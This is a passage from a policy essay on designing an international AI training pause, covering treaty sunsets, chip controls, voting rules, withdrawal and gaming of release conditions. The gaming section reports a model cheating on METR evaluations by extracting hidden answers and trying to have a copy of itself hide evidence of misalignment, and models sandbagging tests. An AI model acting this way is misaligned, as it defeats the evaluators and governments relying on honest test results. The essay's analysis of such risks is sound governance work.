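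Finke models the two stages on the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, except that the limits on AI would apply from the start because the technology moves so fast. But if the parties to an AI pause fail to agree on the second stage in year five, they will have no limits on training, just as countries would have had no binding limits on ozone-damaging chemicals without the Montreal Protocol. If AI moves too fast for a first stage without limits, it probably also moves too fast for the limits to lapse after year five.

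A partial default would fit Finke's reasoning better. If the parties were deadlocked after five years, the cap could rise from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, with the usual gate and every inspection still in place. Governments that wanted to end the limits completely and governments that wanted no increase would both have to keep negotiating. Some states might refuse to join without a guaranteed end date, although Finke's proposal gives them a way out besides the sunset clause, since they can withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

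### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a pause that relies on replacing AI chips. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarise it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but lack some of the operations needed for efficient training. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause would last "maybe 10 years".

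Some of the new chips could have one approved model built into their circuits. Companies have little reason to buy such chips today because better models soon make them outdated. A pause would remove that drawback, but the chips still couldn't run a corrected version if someone discovered a serious flaw in the model.

The proposal depends on the small number of suppliers in advanced chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it gets its mirrors from a single German firm. A few governments could therefore control new production. In the meantime, inspectors would have to find and monitor the existing training chips. Fithian argues that cheating on a useful scale would be hard to hide, because Astra needed more than 100,000 chips.

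That number will fall as algorithms improve. If training efficiency rose threefold every year, someone could match Astra in the same training time with about 400 of the same chips after five years, and with two after ten. The pause should slow this progress, since researchers could run fewer large experiments. But a ten-year pause would probably require either much slower progress or strict limits on algorithm research. Eichengreen et al. acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on how fast algorithms improve.

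Governments could legally end the pause early whenever they all agreed, but factories would then have to go back to making training chips and data centres would have to install them. Finke notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the shortest planned build time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Including the time to make the chips, the first large training run might start a year or two after the decision. Ending the pause would be much easier in its second year than in its eighth, because many of the old chips would still be in place.

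This delay protects against a badly timed end. If the agreement lapsed or a government left, nobody could train a much larger model the next day, because there would be no large stock of idle training chips. The delay also reduces the problem of the last year, when each government expects the other to rush. But if researchers solved alignment in the fourth year, people would wait longer than necessary for the benefits.

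As a partial remedy, the Mint article suggests keeping some training chips in scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could use them for declared work. About 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, so a fairly small preserve would be enough for the first steps after a pause. It would have to be very well guarded because it would hold some of the few training chips left in the world.

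### When another year is worth the wait

Governments that review a pause every year need a way to decide whether to extend it. One simple rule is to wait another year as long as

fall in risk × loss from a catastrophe > benefits forgone + chance of a breakdown × cost of a breakdown.

As an illustration, let one unit be the benefit people lose when more advanced AI arrives a year later. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and has a 20% chance of happening if training resumes today. Safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year. The pause has a 5% chance of breaking down in any year, and a breakdown would do 20 units of harm by starting a race. The expected loss from a year of waiting is therefore 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units. If the yearly chance of a breakdown is 15% instead, the expected loss is 4 units.

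| Year of waiting | Risk at the start | Risk at the end | Gain from waiting | Wait at 5% breakdown? | Wait at 15% breakdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 5.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 15% | 11.3% | 3.8 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 11.3% | 8.4% | 2.8 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 8.4% | 6.3% | 2.1 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 6.3% | 4.7% | 1.6 | No | No |

At 5%, governments should wait four years and resume with a risk of about 6%. At 15%, they should resume after one year, even though the risk is still 15%, because a fragile pause is a poor way to reduce it. Few people would willingly accept a risk that high, so governments would do better to make the pause more stable.

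In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries benefit enough to keep cooperating voluntarily for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed national interests and are not forecasts. But even 31.8 months is about half of Finke's five years, so cheaper verification may lengthen a pause more than a later end date in the treaty would.

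A pause may sacrifice less than it first appears to, because people would keep finding uses for existing models. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that today's capabilities could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped now. If so, society would lose less from a year's delay early in a pause than from one later, when people have exhausted the easier uses.

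People will disagree most about how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that, if the aim is to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of over ten million years. If the loss is that large, the benefits given up during a pause hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether the pause will hold and whether research is reducing the risk. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will give more weight to the harm of delay, since some of them may die of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure.

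The rule is also based on only the next year, which can mislead governments if research starts slowly. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for four years while researchers build their tools, then falls to 2% in the fifth. Governments following the rule would end the pause immediately, because the first year brings no gain. But waiting five years would gain 18 units and lose about 10. Before ending a pause for lack of progress, governments should compare resuming now with resuming at several later dates, including dates by which researchers expect a major result.

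## Who decides that a pause is over

Suppose two test models trained with 10^25 FLOP pass every required test. The United States wants to raise the cap, China wants another year of study, and a third country, tired of waiting, threatens to leave the treaty. The dispute involves three separate kinds of authority: judging whether the evidence meets the condition, deciding whether to loosen the limits, and leaving the treaty, which each government may be able to do without anyone else's approval.

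A finding is a judgment about facts, such as whether a monitoring method works. Loosening the limits also requires a decision about how much risk to accept. In 1983 the US National Research Council made a similar distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, in a report mainly about hazardous chemicals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single American government project to build human-level AI, explains that if people mix the two jobs, their preferences can distort their estimate of the risk, and others may stop trusting it. The council did not recommend separate staff for the two jobs because it feared the groups would communicate poorly. The 2025 proposal favours a separate team for AI because rivalry between countries could also distort the estimates.

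Separating the power to judge safety from the power to end the pause makes it easier for governments to be honest about their reasons. A government might accept that the models are safe and still refuse to let training resume because it fears unemployment. If it also controlled the safety finding, it would be tempted to claim that the models had failed their tests.

### Bodies that could hold these powers

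An expert council is the natural body to make findings, but governments must decide how binding those findings are. American institutions offer several models. In 1945 four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which counselled the president on nuclear energy, but their advice was not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board makes recommendations that the Department of Energy must answer but may reject. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets binding rules for reactors. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a board of technical experts with binding power over training at each new level of compute, but no say in strategy, such as how to negotiate with rivals after a pause.

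Treaty drafters could require a favourable finding from the council before governments raise the cap, but let governments decline to raise it after such a finding if they publish their reasons within, say, 60 days. This should ease Finke's worry that states will not join if experts can overrule them. The drawback is that a favourable finding would not guarantee an end to the pause.

An executive body made up of the leading powers could decide when to loosen the limits. It could act quickly, and it would include the countries without which the treaty would fail under any arrangement. But most other countries would have no vote on a risk they share.

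Giving every party a veto would be fairer but much slower. If each government independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a safe increase, all of them will agree 81% of the time with two governments, 59% with five, and only 12% with twenty. A large majority, such as the three-quarters that the International Whaling Commission requires, avoids this problem, but the United States or China might leave if outvoted. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a related system in which AI chips enforce rules that major states approve jointly, and suggests that smaller states could form a bloc and share one approval.

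Each national government could also decide for its own developers. That would preserve the most sovereignty, but governments would match the pace of the least cautious one to avoid falling behind. A treaty with a shared cap could still allow any government to keep stricter limits at home.

### How the US-China Executive Council would work

The MIRI draft's Executive Council, which decides by consensus between the United States and China, appoints a Director-General to run the technical body. The term is four years and can be renewed once. A Director-General who wants a second term has reason not to offend either government, so is a poor choice to judge alone whether training is safe.

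The Council could loosen the limits in two ways. Under Article III, it can choose not to veto a higher compute threshold set by the technical body. The article sets no deadline for a veto, so a government might claim the right to reverse an increase months later. Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the agreement. The other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. The Council may invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information.

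A higher cap might not let developers start training. If American and Chinese inspectors still had to approve each monitored run, either government could agree to raise the cap and then have its inspectors refuse every run. Drafters should list the grounds on which an inspector may refuse.

Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, while the Council's small size lets it adapt quickly. Consensus between rivals protects well against haste by one of them, but much less well if both want to resume early, for example because their economies are struggling, since the draft gives nobody else the power to stop them. A binding expert finding would fill this gap.

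### A vote among nine experts

An expert council also needs a voting rule. Suppose it has nine members who each judge correctly with probability 0.8 and whose errors are independent. If resuming is unsafe, the chance that exactly *k* members wrongly vote to lift the pause is C(9,*k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(9−*k*), where C(9,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. Adding the results for *k* = 5 through 9 gives the chance that a simple majority wrongly lifts the pause.

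| Votes needed to lift the pause | Wrongly lifts it when resuming is unsafe | Wrongly keeps it when resuming is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | 87% |

Requiring seven votes instead of five makes a wrong return to training about 60 times less likely, but a needless delay 13 times more likely. If safe and unsafe are equally likely before the vote, the odds that resuming is safe are only 4 to 1 after a five-to-four vote in favour, 64 to 1 after six to three, and 1,024 to 1 after seven to two. Requiring seven votes makes sense if a wrong return would be more than 64 times as harmful as a needless delay. Anyone who thinks a wrong return could end in human extinction, while a needless delay might last only until the next vote, will probably accept that the difference in harm is that large.

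Repeated votes are another reason for a strict voting rule. If the council voted ten times on the same unsafe step, and its members judged it afresh each time, there would be about an 18% chance that a simple majority would approve it at least once. If approval required seven members, the chance would be about 0.3%. The treaty should also require new evidence before each new vote, so that governments in a hurry can't keep asking until the council approves.

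### Shared evidence and national instructions

These error rates are too optimistic, because experts who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 10% of unsafe cases the model behaves well only because it recognises its tests, and all nine members trust the results. The council then wrongly lifts the pause in at least 10% of unsafe cases, even if it needs seven votes, and adding members would not help. In the extreme case, where all nine members follow a single report that is right 80% of the time, the council is wrong 20% of the time under every voting rule.

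Adding independent sources of evidence would help the council more than adding members. For example, three groups within the council could each rely on a different team of testers with its own methods, and vote before comparing results.

Instructions from governments also make votes less independent. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with several representatives would have an incentive to force them to vote as a bloc. Suppose the United States, China and a group of other countries each appoint three members and tell them how to vote. Reaching seven votes then requires all three blocs, because two blocs have only six. If each bloc independently judges correctly 80% of the time, the council wrongly lifts the pause in 0.8% of unsafe cases and wrongly keeps it in 49% of safe ones. If the council needs only a simple majority, two blocs are enough, and both error rates are about 10%.

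A government may also instruct its members for reasons unrelated to safety. If one government always told its three members to keep the pause, the other six could not supply the seven votes needed to end it. A secret ballot and long fixed terms would make instructions harder to enforce. Drafters could also limit each government to two of the nine seats, so that none could block a finding alone. Governments would accept this more readily if they still had their own say over loosening the limits.

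### Why tightening should be easier than loosening

The main argument for requiring fewer people to agree to stop training than to restart it is that a mistaken restart may be impossible to undo. Governments that halt a training run for a week without good reason lose a week, but they may have no chance to correct the mistake if they allow a run that produces an uncontrollable system.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* applies the idea inside a single organisation. Any member of the technical staff could stop a run by telling one designated colleague, much as anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord if they suspect a fault. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so it could not manipulate them. The person who requested the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a credible concern would reach the board within several more hours. An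 employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but the need for senior approval after an hour would limit the damage. Resuming the run would require a safety case and the votes of a supermajority of the board.

The MIRI draft gives its Director-General a similar emergency power to change the compute thresholds at once if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Suppose researchers discover an algorithm that makes training at 10^24 FLOP dangerous, and the Director-General cuts the cap to 10^23. If either government refuses approval, the cap returns to 10^24 after 30 days, even though the algorithm is just as dangerous. An emergency cut should instead last until both governments agree to remove it.

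A rule that makes tightening easy can also be abused. Aarne and Petrie worry that a group of states could impose rules designed to harm a rival, for example by slowing a type of chip that only the rival uses. Their basic design therefore requires every approver to agree to new rules, but this lets the least worried state block any new restriction. They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This could suit governments that adopt very strict limits after a major incident and loosen them as they learn more, but they could not tighten the rules if they later discovered a new danger.

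Making a pause difficult to loosen could also let one state deny everyone the benefits of better AI. That state might withhold its vote to win concessions, or to hold back its rivals while it continues to train AI in secret. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger in their system, in which a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to renew the permission that keeps other countries' chips running.

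They also argue in favour of the veto that AI development could affect the survival of people everywhere, so requiring every major power's consent may be reasonable. That is persuasive for a large increase in the cap but much less so for a small medical model trained in a sealed site. The treaty could let a simple majority approve the medical run and reserve the veto for larger steps. It could also make each veto expire after six months unless the government that cast it names a specific danger and the expert council finds that danger plausible. A government could still delay the end of a pause, but it would have to keep giving reasons that withstand scrutiny.

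### Leaving without permission

A government that loses the argument over ending the pause may still be able to leave the treaty. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, Article 56 does not allow a state to withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Drafters could make withdrawal unlawful by leaving out a withdrawal clause and making clear that the parties intend no right to leave, though they could not force a major power to comply.

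Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks a likely case is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. A government that signed the MIRI draft could hardly call this unforeseen, because the draft contains rules for acting against such a country. A government would also struggle to use Article 62 to leave after researchers solved alignment, because the parties had been waiting for that to happen. Drafters who want to allow withdrawal in either case should say so in the treaty.

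The MIRI draft, like many arms treaties, lets a state withdraw after "extraordinary events", and that state decides whether the events qualify.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under the NPT's version of this clause in 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that it needed only one more day's notice. The United States still considers North Korea to be violating the treaty. A pause treaty should at least require a state that cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

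The United States used nearly identical wording to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Russia criticised the decision but accepted that the treaty allowed it. The threat Bush described came from outside the treaty, and an AI project in a country outside a pause could give the United States or China a similar reason to leave, even while both were complying.

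### How much notice a state should give

Finke recommends four months' notice, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a site for them, a member that gives notice then should be free to train before that country catches up. A longer notice period could leave the member behind. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, falling at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

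Finke assumes that a training run at the cap needs roughly one frontier data centre. But under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, about 1,000 H100s could complete the run in a month, and a country could probably install them in an existing building within weeks. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would then also have to be weeks, which would leave the remaining members little time to respond. Monitoring chips in countries outside the treaty would be better, so that members learn of a rival's plans before construction starts. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

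Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves. But under their 12-month withdrawal terms, a government that wants to leave because it fears an outside rival would have to give up the chips it needs to compete, so it might prefer to break the treaty openly. They also mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, require chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them. A state could then still leave the treaty legally, but it could not keep its computing power.

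## Gaming and lobbying over the conditions

The people who decide when a pause ends will rely on written conditions, and companies and governments with a lot at stake will try to influence the result. *Premature satisfaction* happens when developers meet a condition on paper while the risk it was meant to address remains. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen only on the morning of announced inspections can get a good grade and still make its customers ill.

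Chip owners would have a large incentive to game the conditions or lobby over them. 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. If they stood idle and lost a quarter of their value each year, their owner would lose about $65 million a month. Spending $20 million on lobbyists, or on engineers who only prepare models for the tests, would pay for itself if training resumed ten days sooner. Using the chips to run existing models would reduce the loss, but the owner would still give up whatever a better model could earn.

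Developers can prematurely meet the conditions for resuming training by optimising for the test, choosing the test, getting the rule weakened or preparing for a known end date.

### Optimising for the test

Developers optimise for a test when they improve the score without reducing the danger, for example by training a model on similar questions. A model can also game a test on its own.

METR (2026) encountered this in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that would reveal information about the hidden tests.

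The result depended on how METR scored the cheating. Suppose a treaty lets the compute cap rise only if the best permitted model has a time horizon below 24 hours, because governments believe such a model cannot carry out long research projects alone.

| How the cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Below 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
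| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | No |

Governments would raise the cap under METR's standard method but keep it under either of the other two. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons anywhere near 270 hours.

The standard method gives a model no credit for answers it got by cheating, which makes sense when a high score is an achievement. But a model passes this gate by scoring low, so each cheating attempt that METR detected would bring it closer to passing. Prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a developer who controlled them could change the result without changing the model. METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

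A capable model might deliberately do badly on tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, researchers have caught models doing this after inferring that a high score would prevent their release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging among the risks that OpenAI was still researching and did not yet formally track.

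Governments could avoid rewarding low scores by requiring a high score on a safety test instead, but that score may have little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, warns that some of them may actually measure general capability. Suppose models with general ability scores of 60, 70 and 80 get 62, 71 and 80 on a safety test, and a new model with an ability score of 90 gets 89. That is the best safety score so far, but it is also what the trend in the earlier scores predicts for a model of that ability, so the developer may have done nothing to improve safety. A treaty with a pass mark of 85 would let this model through because it is more capable, even though growing capability was the reason for the pause.

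Researchers could correct for this by comparing safety methods on the same model, or by subtracting the score that a model's general ability predicts. *Safetywashing* expresses doubt that a norm of doing so would last. Early research on whether models can handle distorted inputs proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually returned to tests on which more capable models did better. Developers under a pause would have even more reason to abandon the correction, so drafters should write it into the treaty.

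*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests have to measure potential for harm, which can grow as performance improves. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but people may judge it less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. The paper also points out that the ability to teach chemistry can help someone do harm, so safety depends on who uses a model and in what setting. Governments should therefore not treat a model as safe for the public just because it passed a gate for a few thousand approved users.

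### Choosing the test

A developer that controls how hard a test is may be able to pass it without training for it. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The goal covered its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran between April and September.

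The achievement may well be real, and Anthropic published the goal and deadline in advance. But Anthropic also ran both sides of the comparison and judged the result. Smaller prizes or a shorter bounty would have made the outsiders easier to beat, so a treaty body would have to set the prizes and the length of the bounty itself.

Companies can also choose which documents to submit. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for SB 53, a California AI law, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He sees this as evidence that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the most important measures and handle differing legal requirements separately. That is reasonable, but a treaty body should ask for the documents that managers used to make their decision.

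### Weakening the rule

Changing a rule can be easier than meeting it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic publishes each new version with an explanation, so outsiders can see how the policy has loosened.

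| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three, and no fixed sixfold safety margin | Rushed tests are worse, and nobody can calculate the right margin precisely |
| May 2025 | Security against theft no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse |
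| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | If one company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace |

Before the first change, Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late and had not designed some of its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It disclosed both lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk. The new rules may be better, but Anthropic adopted them after falling short of the old ones, and an applicant under a treaty should not be able to change its own conditions after failing to meet them. The second change narrowed a security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it.

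Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons for dropping the pledge to pause. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time researchers finished them. Anthropic thought this unclear evidence would not persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

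Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match that case. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is when stopping would hurt the company most. The company can still pause in that situation, as it did in November 2026.

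GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. But thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Companies do copy one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

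Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining its higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily comply. The company says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Openly dropping a rule is better than quietly making it meaningless, because other people can see that the protection is gone.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model with weaker safeguards. The only reason it gives is the need to respond to changes among frontier developers. Presumably it thinks that holding back its own model protects people less once a similar one is available elsewhere. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards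 at a "more protective" level, which probably means more protective than the rival's.

The check on overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because each company could argue that its own contribution is too small to matter. If five companies relaxed their safeguards one after another, and each added one percentage point to a risk that started at 10%, the overall risk would rise to 15%.

Companies also tighten their rules. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI described the new framework it began writing in August 2026 as part of a broader move to higher standards. But it started the rewrite as its models were approaching or crossing the old thresholds, when a company has the most to gain from a looser rule.

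A treaty binding every leading developer would remove the main reason Anthropic gives, which OpenAI seems to share. Member governments could still make the same argument about a country outside the treaty, and the evidence about a model could be just as ambiguous.

### Preparing for a known end date

If a pause ends on a fixed date, everyone can meet its only condition by waiting, and can use the time to prepare. Japan prepared for the end of the Washington Naval Treaty in this way. Its navy began designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, while the treaty's limits still applied, and started building it in 1937, the year after they ended. The ship's guns had a calibre of 46 centimetres, above the treaty's limit of about 41.

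AI developers could legally prepare for the end of a pause by building data centres, collecting training data and testing their methods in hundreds of small runs. Finke suggests that governments might have to extend the limits to cover such preparations, which would make the limits harder to enforce. Inspectors would struggle to prove, for example, that a company had built a data centre for the next training run and not for its current customers.

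Finke also expects a known end date to bring lobbyists together. Companies that might otherwise press different officials at different times could all concentrate on one renewal vote. Supporters of the pause could do the same, but would probably have less money.

### Blocking a justified end

Some people will try to keep the limits after the danger has passed. A company with the best permitted model might want a cap that stops rivals from overtaking it, and a government that is behind in AI might want more time to catch up.

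The simplest way to game the conditions is to change them after they have been met. For example, a treaty might require monitors to catch 95% of a model's attempts at sabotage in a test. If developers reach 96%, a government that dislikes the result could demand 99%, and then demand a test with a different set of attacks.

New demands can also be sincere. METR found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, because OpenAI had reported that Sol tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misalignment, but a developer might still complain that no result would ever satisfy METR. METR adds that ordinary tests before release cannot settle whether a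 model is hiding misbehaviour, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Evaluators who expect this problem should specify before testing what access and evidence would convince them that a well-behaved model is not hiding anything.

Finke warns that opponents of resumption could also provoke an incident. Under a rule that requires two years without serious harm, one successful provocation every two years would keep the cap in place forever. A saboteur could do this fairly cheaply by paying criminals to misuse an existing model, since existing models would still be available.

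Governments should not ignore incidents that someone caused on purpose, because a safeguard that a saboteur can defeat will not stop an ordinary criminal either. A better rule would stop the two-year clock for up to 90 days while investigators work out what happened, and restart it from zero only if they found a weakness that larger models would probably share. This would make provoking an incident less useful, but investigators would sometimes have to decide without knowing who was responsible.

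### Remedies and their costs

**Secret tests** are harder to optimise for. The questions have to be kept from the model as well as its developer, since Sol searched for hidden answers during the evaluation. However, developers cannot challenge unfair questions they have not seen, and testers must keep writing new questions. Secrecy also lets testers change the questions after seeing a model's answers. To prevent this, they could publish a digital fingerprint of the test beforehand, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. They could then release the questions after the test so that everyone could check them.

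The conditions are harder to game if a model must pass several different kinds of test. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 0.8% chance of passing all three. But a safe model with a 90% chance of passing each would fail at least one 27% of the time, which would delay some safe models. The benefit also disappears if the tests share a flaw. Three safety benchmarks whose scores all track general capability are effectively one measure, and a model that can detect one test may detect them all. A better combination might be a sabotage test, an examination of the model's internal activity and a record of supervised use.

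**Independent evaluators** stop developers from choosing their own tests and judging the results. Anthropic has sensible criteria for its outside reviewers, who must understand how evaluations can mislead, have no financial interest in the company and not depend entirely on AI companies for income. But Anthropic selects the reviewers. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had to approve the choice.

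METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its evaluation of Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns the public not to treat its work as robust formal oversight. Evaluators under a treaty should be able to publish their verdict without the developer's permission. They would need public funding and access to trade secrets, and few people have the skills to do this work.

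The independent evaluators' verdict would need legal force. In Amodei's proposed legislation, the government could block models that independent testing found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This would give evaluators more influence, but it would also give lobbyists more reason to target them.

**Putting the burden of proof on the applicant** prevents developers from benefiting when the evidence is unclear. If a developer had to show with 95% confidence that Sol's time horizon was below 24 hours, Sol would fail under all three scoring methods, because even the lowest estimate's interval reaches 40 hours. If opponents had to show that it was above 24 hours, they would fail under the first two methods, whose intervals start at 5 and 13 hours.

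The rule may delay a safe model until researchers invent a test that can measure its safety. It also lets the applicant choose and present much of the evidence, so it works best when independent evaluators can demand further tests.

**Conditions fixed in advance** are harder to weaken or otherwise change later, but they don't reflect what people learn after setting them. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chat programs. A fixed list of tests from that year would probably have barely covered AI agents that break out of their sandboxes. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often.

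Drafters could instead fix only the question the tests must answer, such as whether inspectors can detect a model that is working against its developer, and leave the choice of tests until each application. Evaluators would choose the tests before seeing any results, and any later change would apply only to the next applicant. If someone discovered a new danger during a review, though, evaluators could add one test for it, with a deadline and a published reason. Governments would still argue about which discoveries justify an extra test, but neither the company nor its rivals could change the rule just because they disliked how the model was doing.

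## Why support and compliance may weaken over time

Good rules for ending a pause are useless if the pause collapses before anyone can apply them. A pause has *legitimacy* while governments and the public accept it as justified, and *compliance* while everyone it binds keeps to its limits.

Support for a pause and compliance with it can weaken separately, and either can fail first. Many drivers support the speed limit outside a school but break it when they are late, and some people pay a tax for years although they think it unjust. During an AI pause, a government whose voters strongly support the limits could still train a model in secret. Companies could also keep obeying inspectors long after most people had stopped supporting the limits, in which case inspectors would report full compliance until a new government lawfully left the treaty.

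### The argument that an open-ended pause decays

People who expect an open-ended pause to decay can give five reasons:

- The benefits that people give up become more visible every year.
- Nobody sees the catastrophe that the pause prevents.
- Cheating gets cheaper.
- The leaders who signed the agreement leave office.
- Nobody can tell the public what would end the pause.

Some of the benefits lost during a pause would be invisible, such as a drug that a more advanced model would have designed. Companies with idle chips would notice their losses, but most people would still have existing models and might not miss better ones.

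Support for a pause may weaken because people cannot see the harm it prevents. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on fixing computer systems that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Incidents involving permitted AI models would remind people of the risk, but a well-run pause should have few serious ones.

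Cheating on a pause gets cheaper as training becomes more efficient, but it becomes more attractive only if inspectors' ability to detect small projects doesn't improve as quickly.

Changes of leadership could weaken or strengthen a government's commitment to a pause. An American president can serve at most two full terms, so a ten-year pause would outlast the president who signed the agreement.

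Drafters can deal with the last reason by writing down what would end the pause, but the history of whaling shows that this may not be enough.

### When a country gains by staying in

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. They assume that a country that pauses may still build it safely later. Racing makes a country more likely to build it first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, on the same scale.

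Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes all the benefits, and both are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, so staying in the pause is worth 0.5. A country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*).

This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so the country gains by staying in if its leaders think a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

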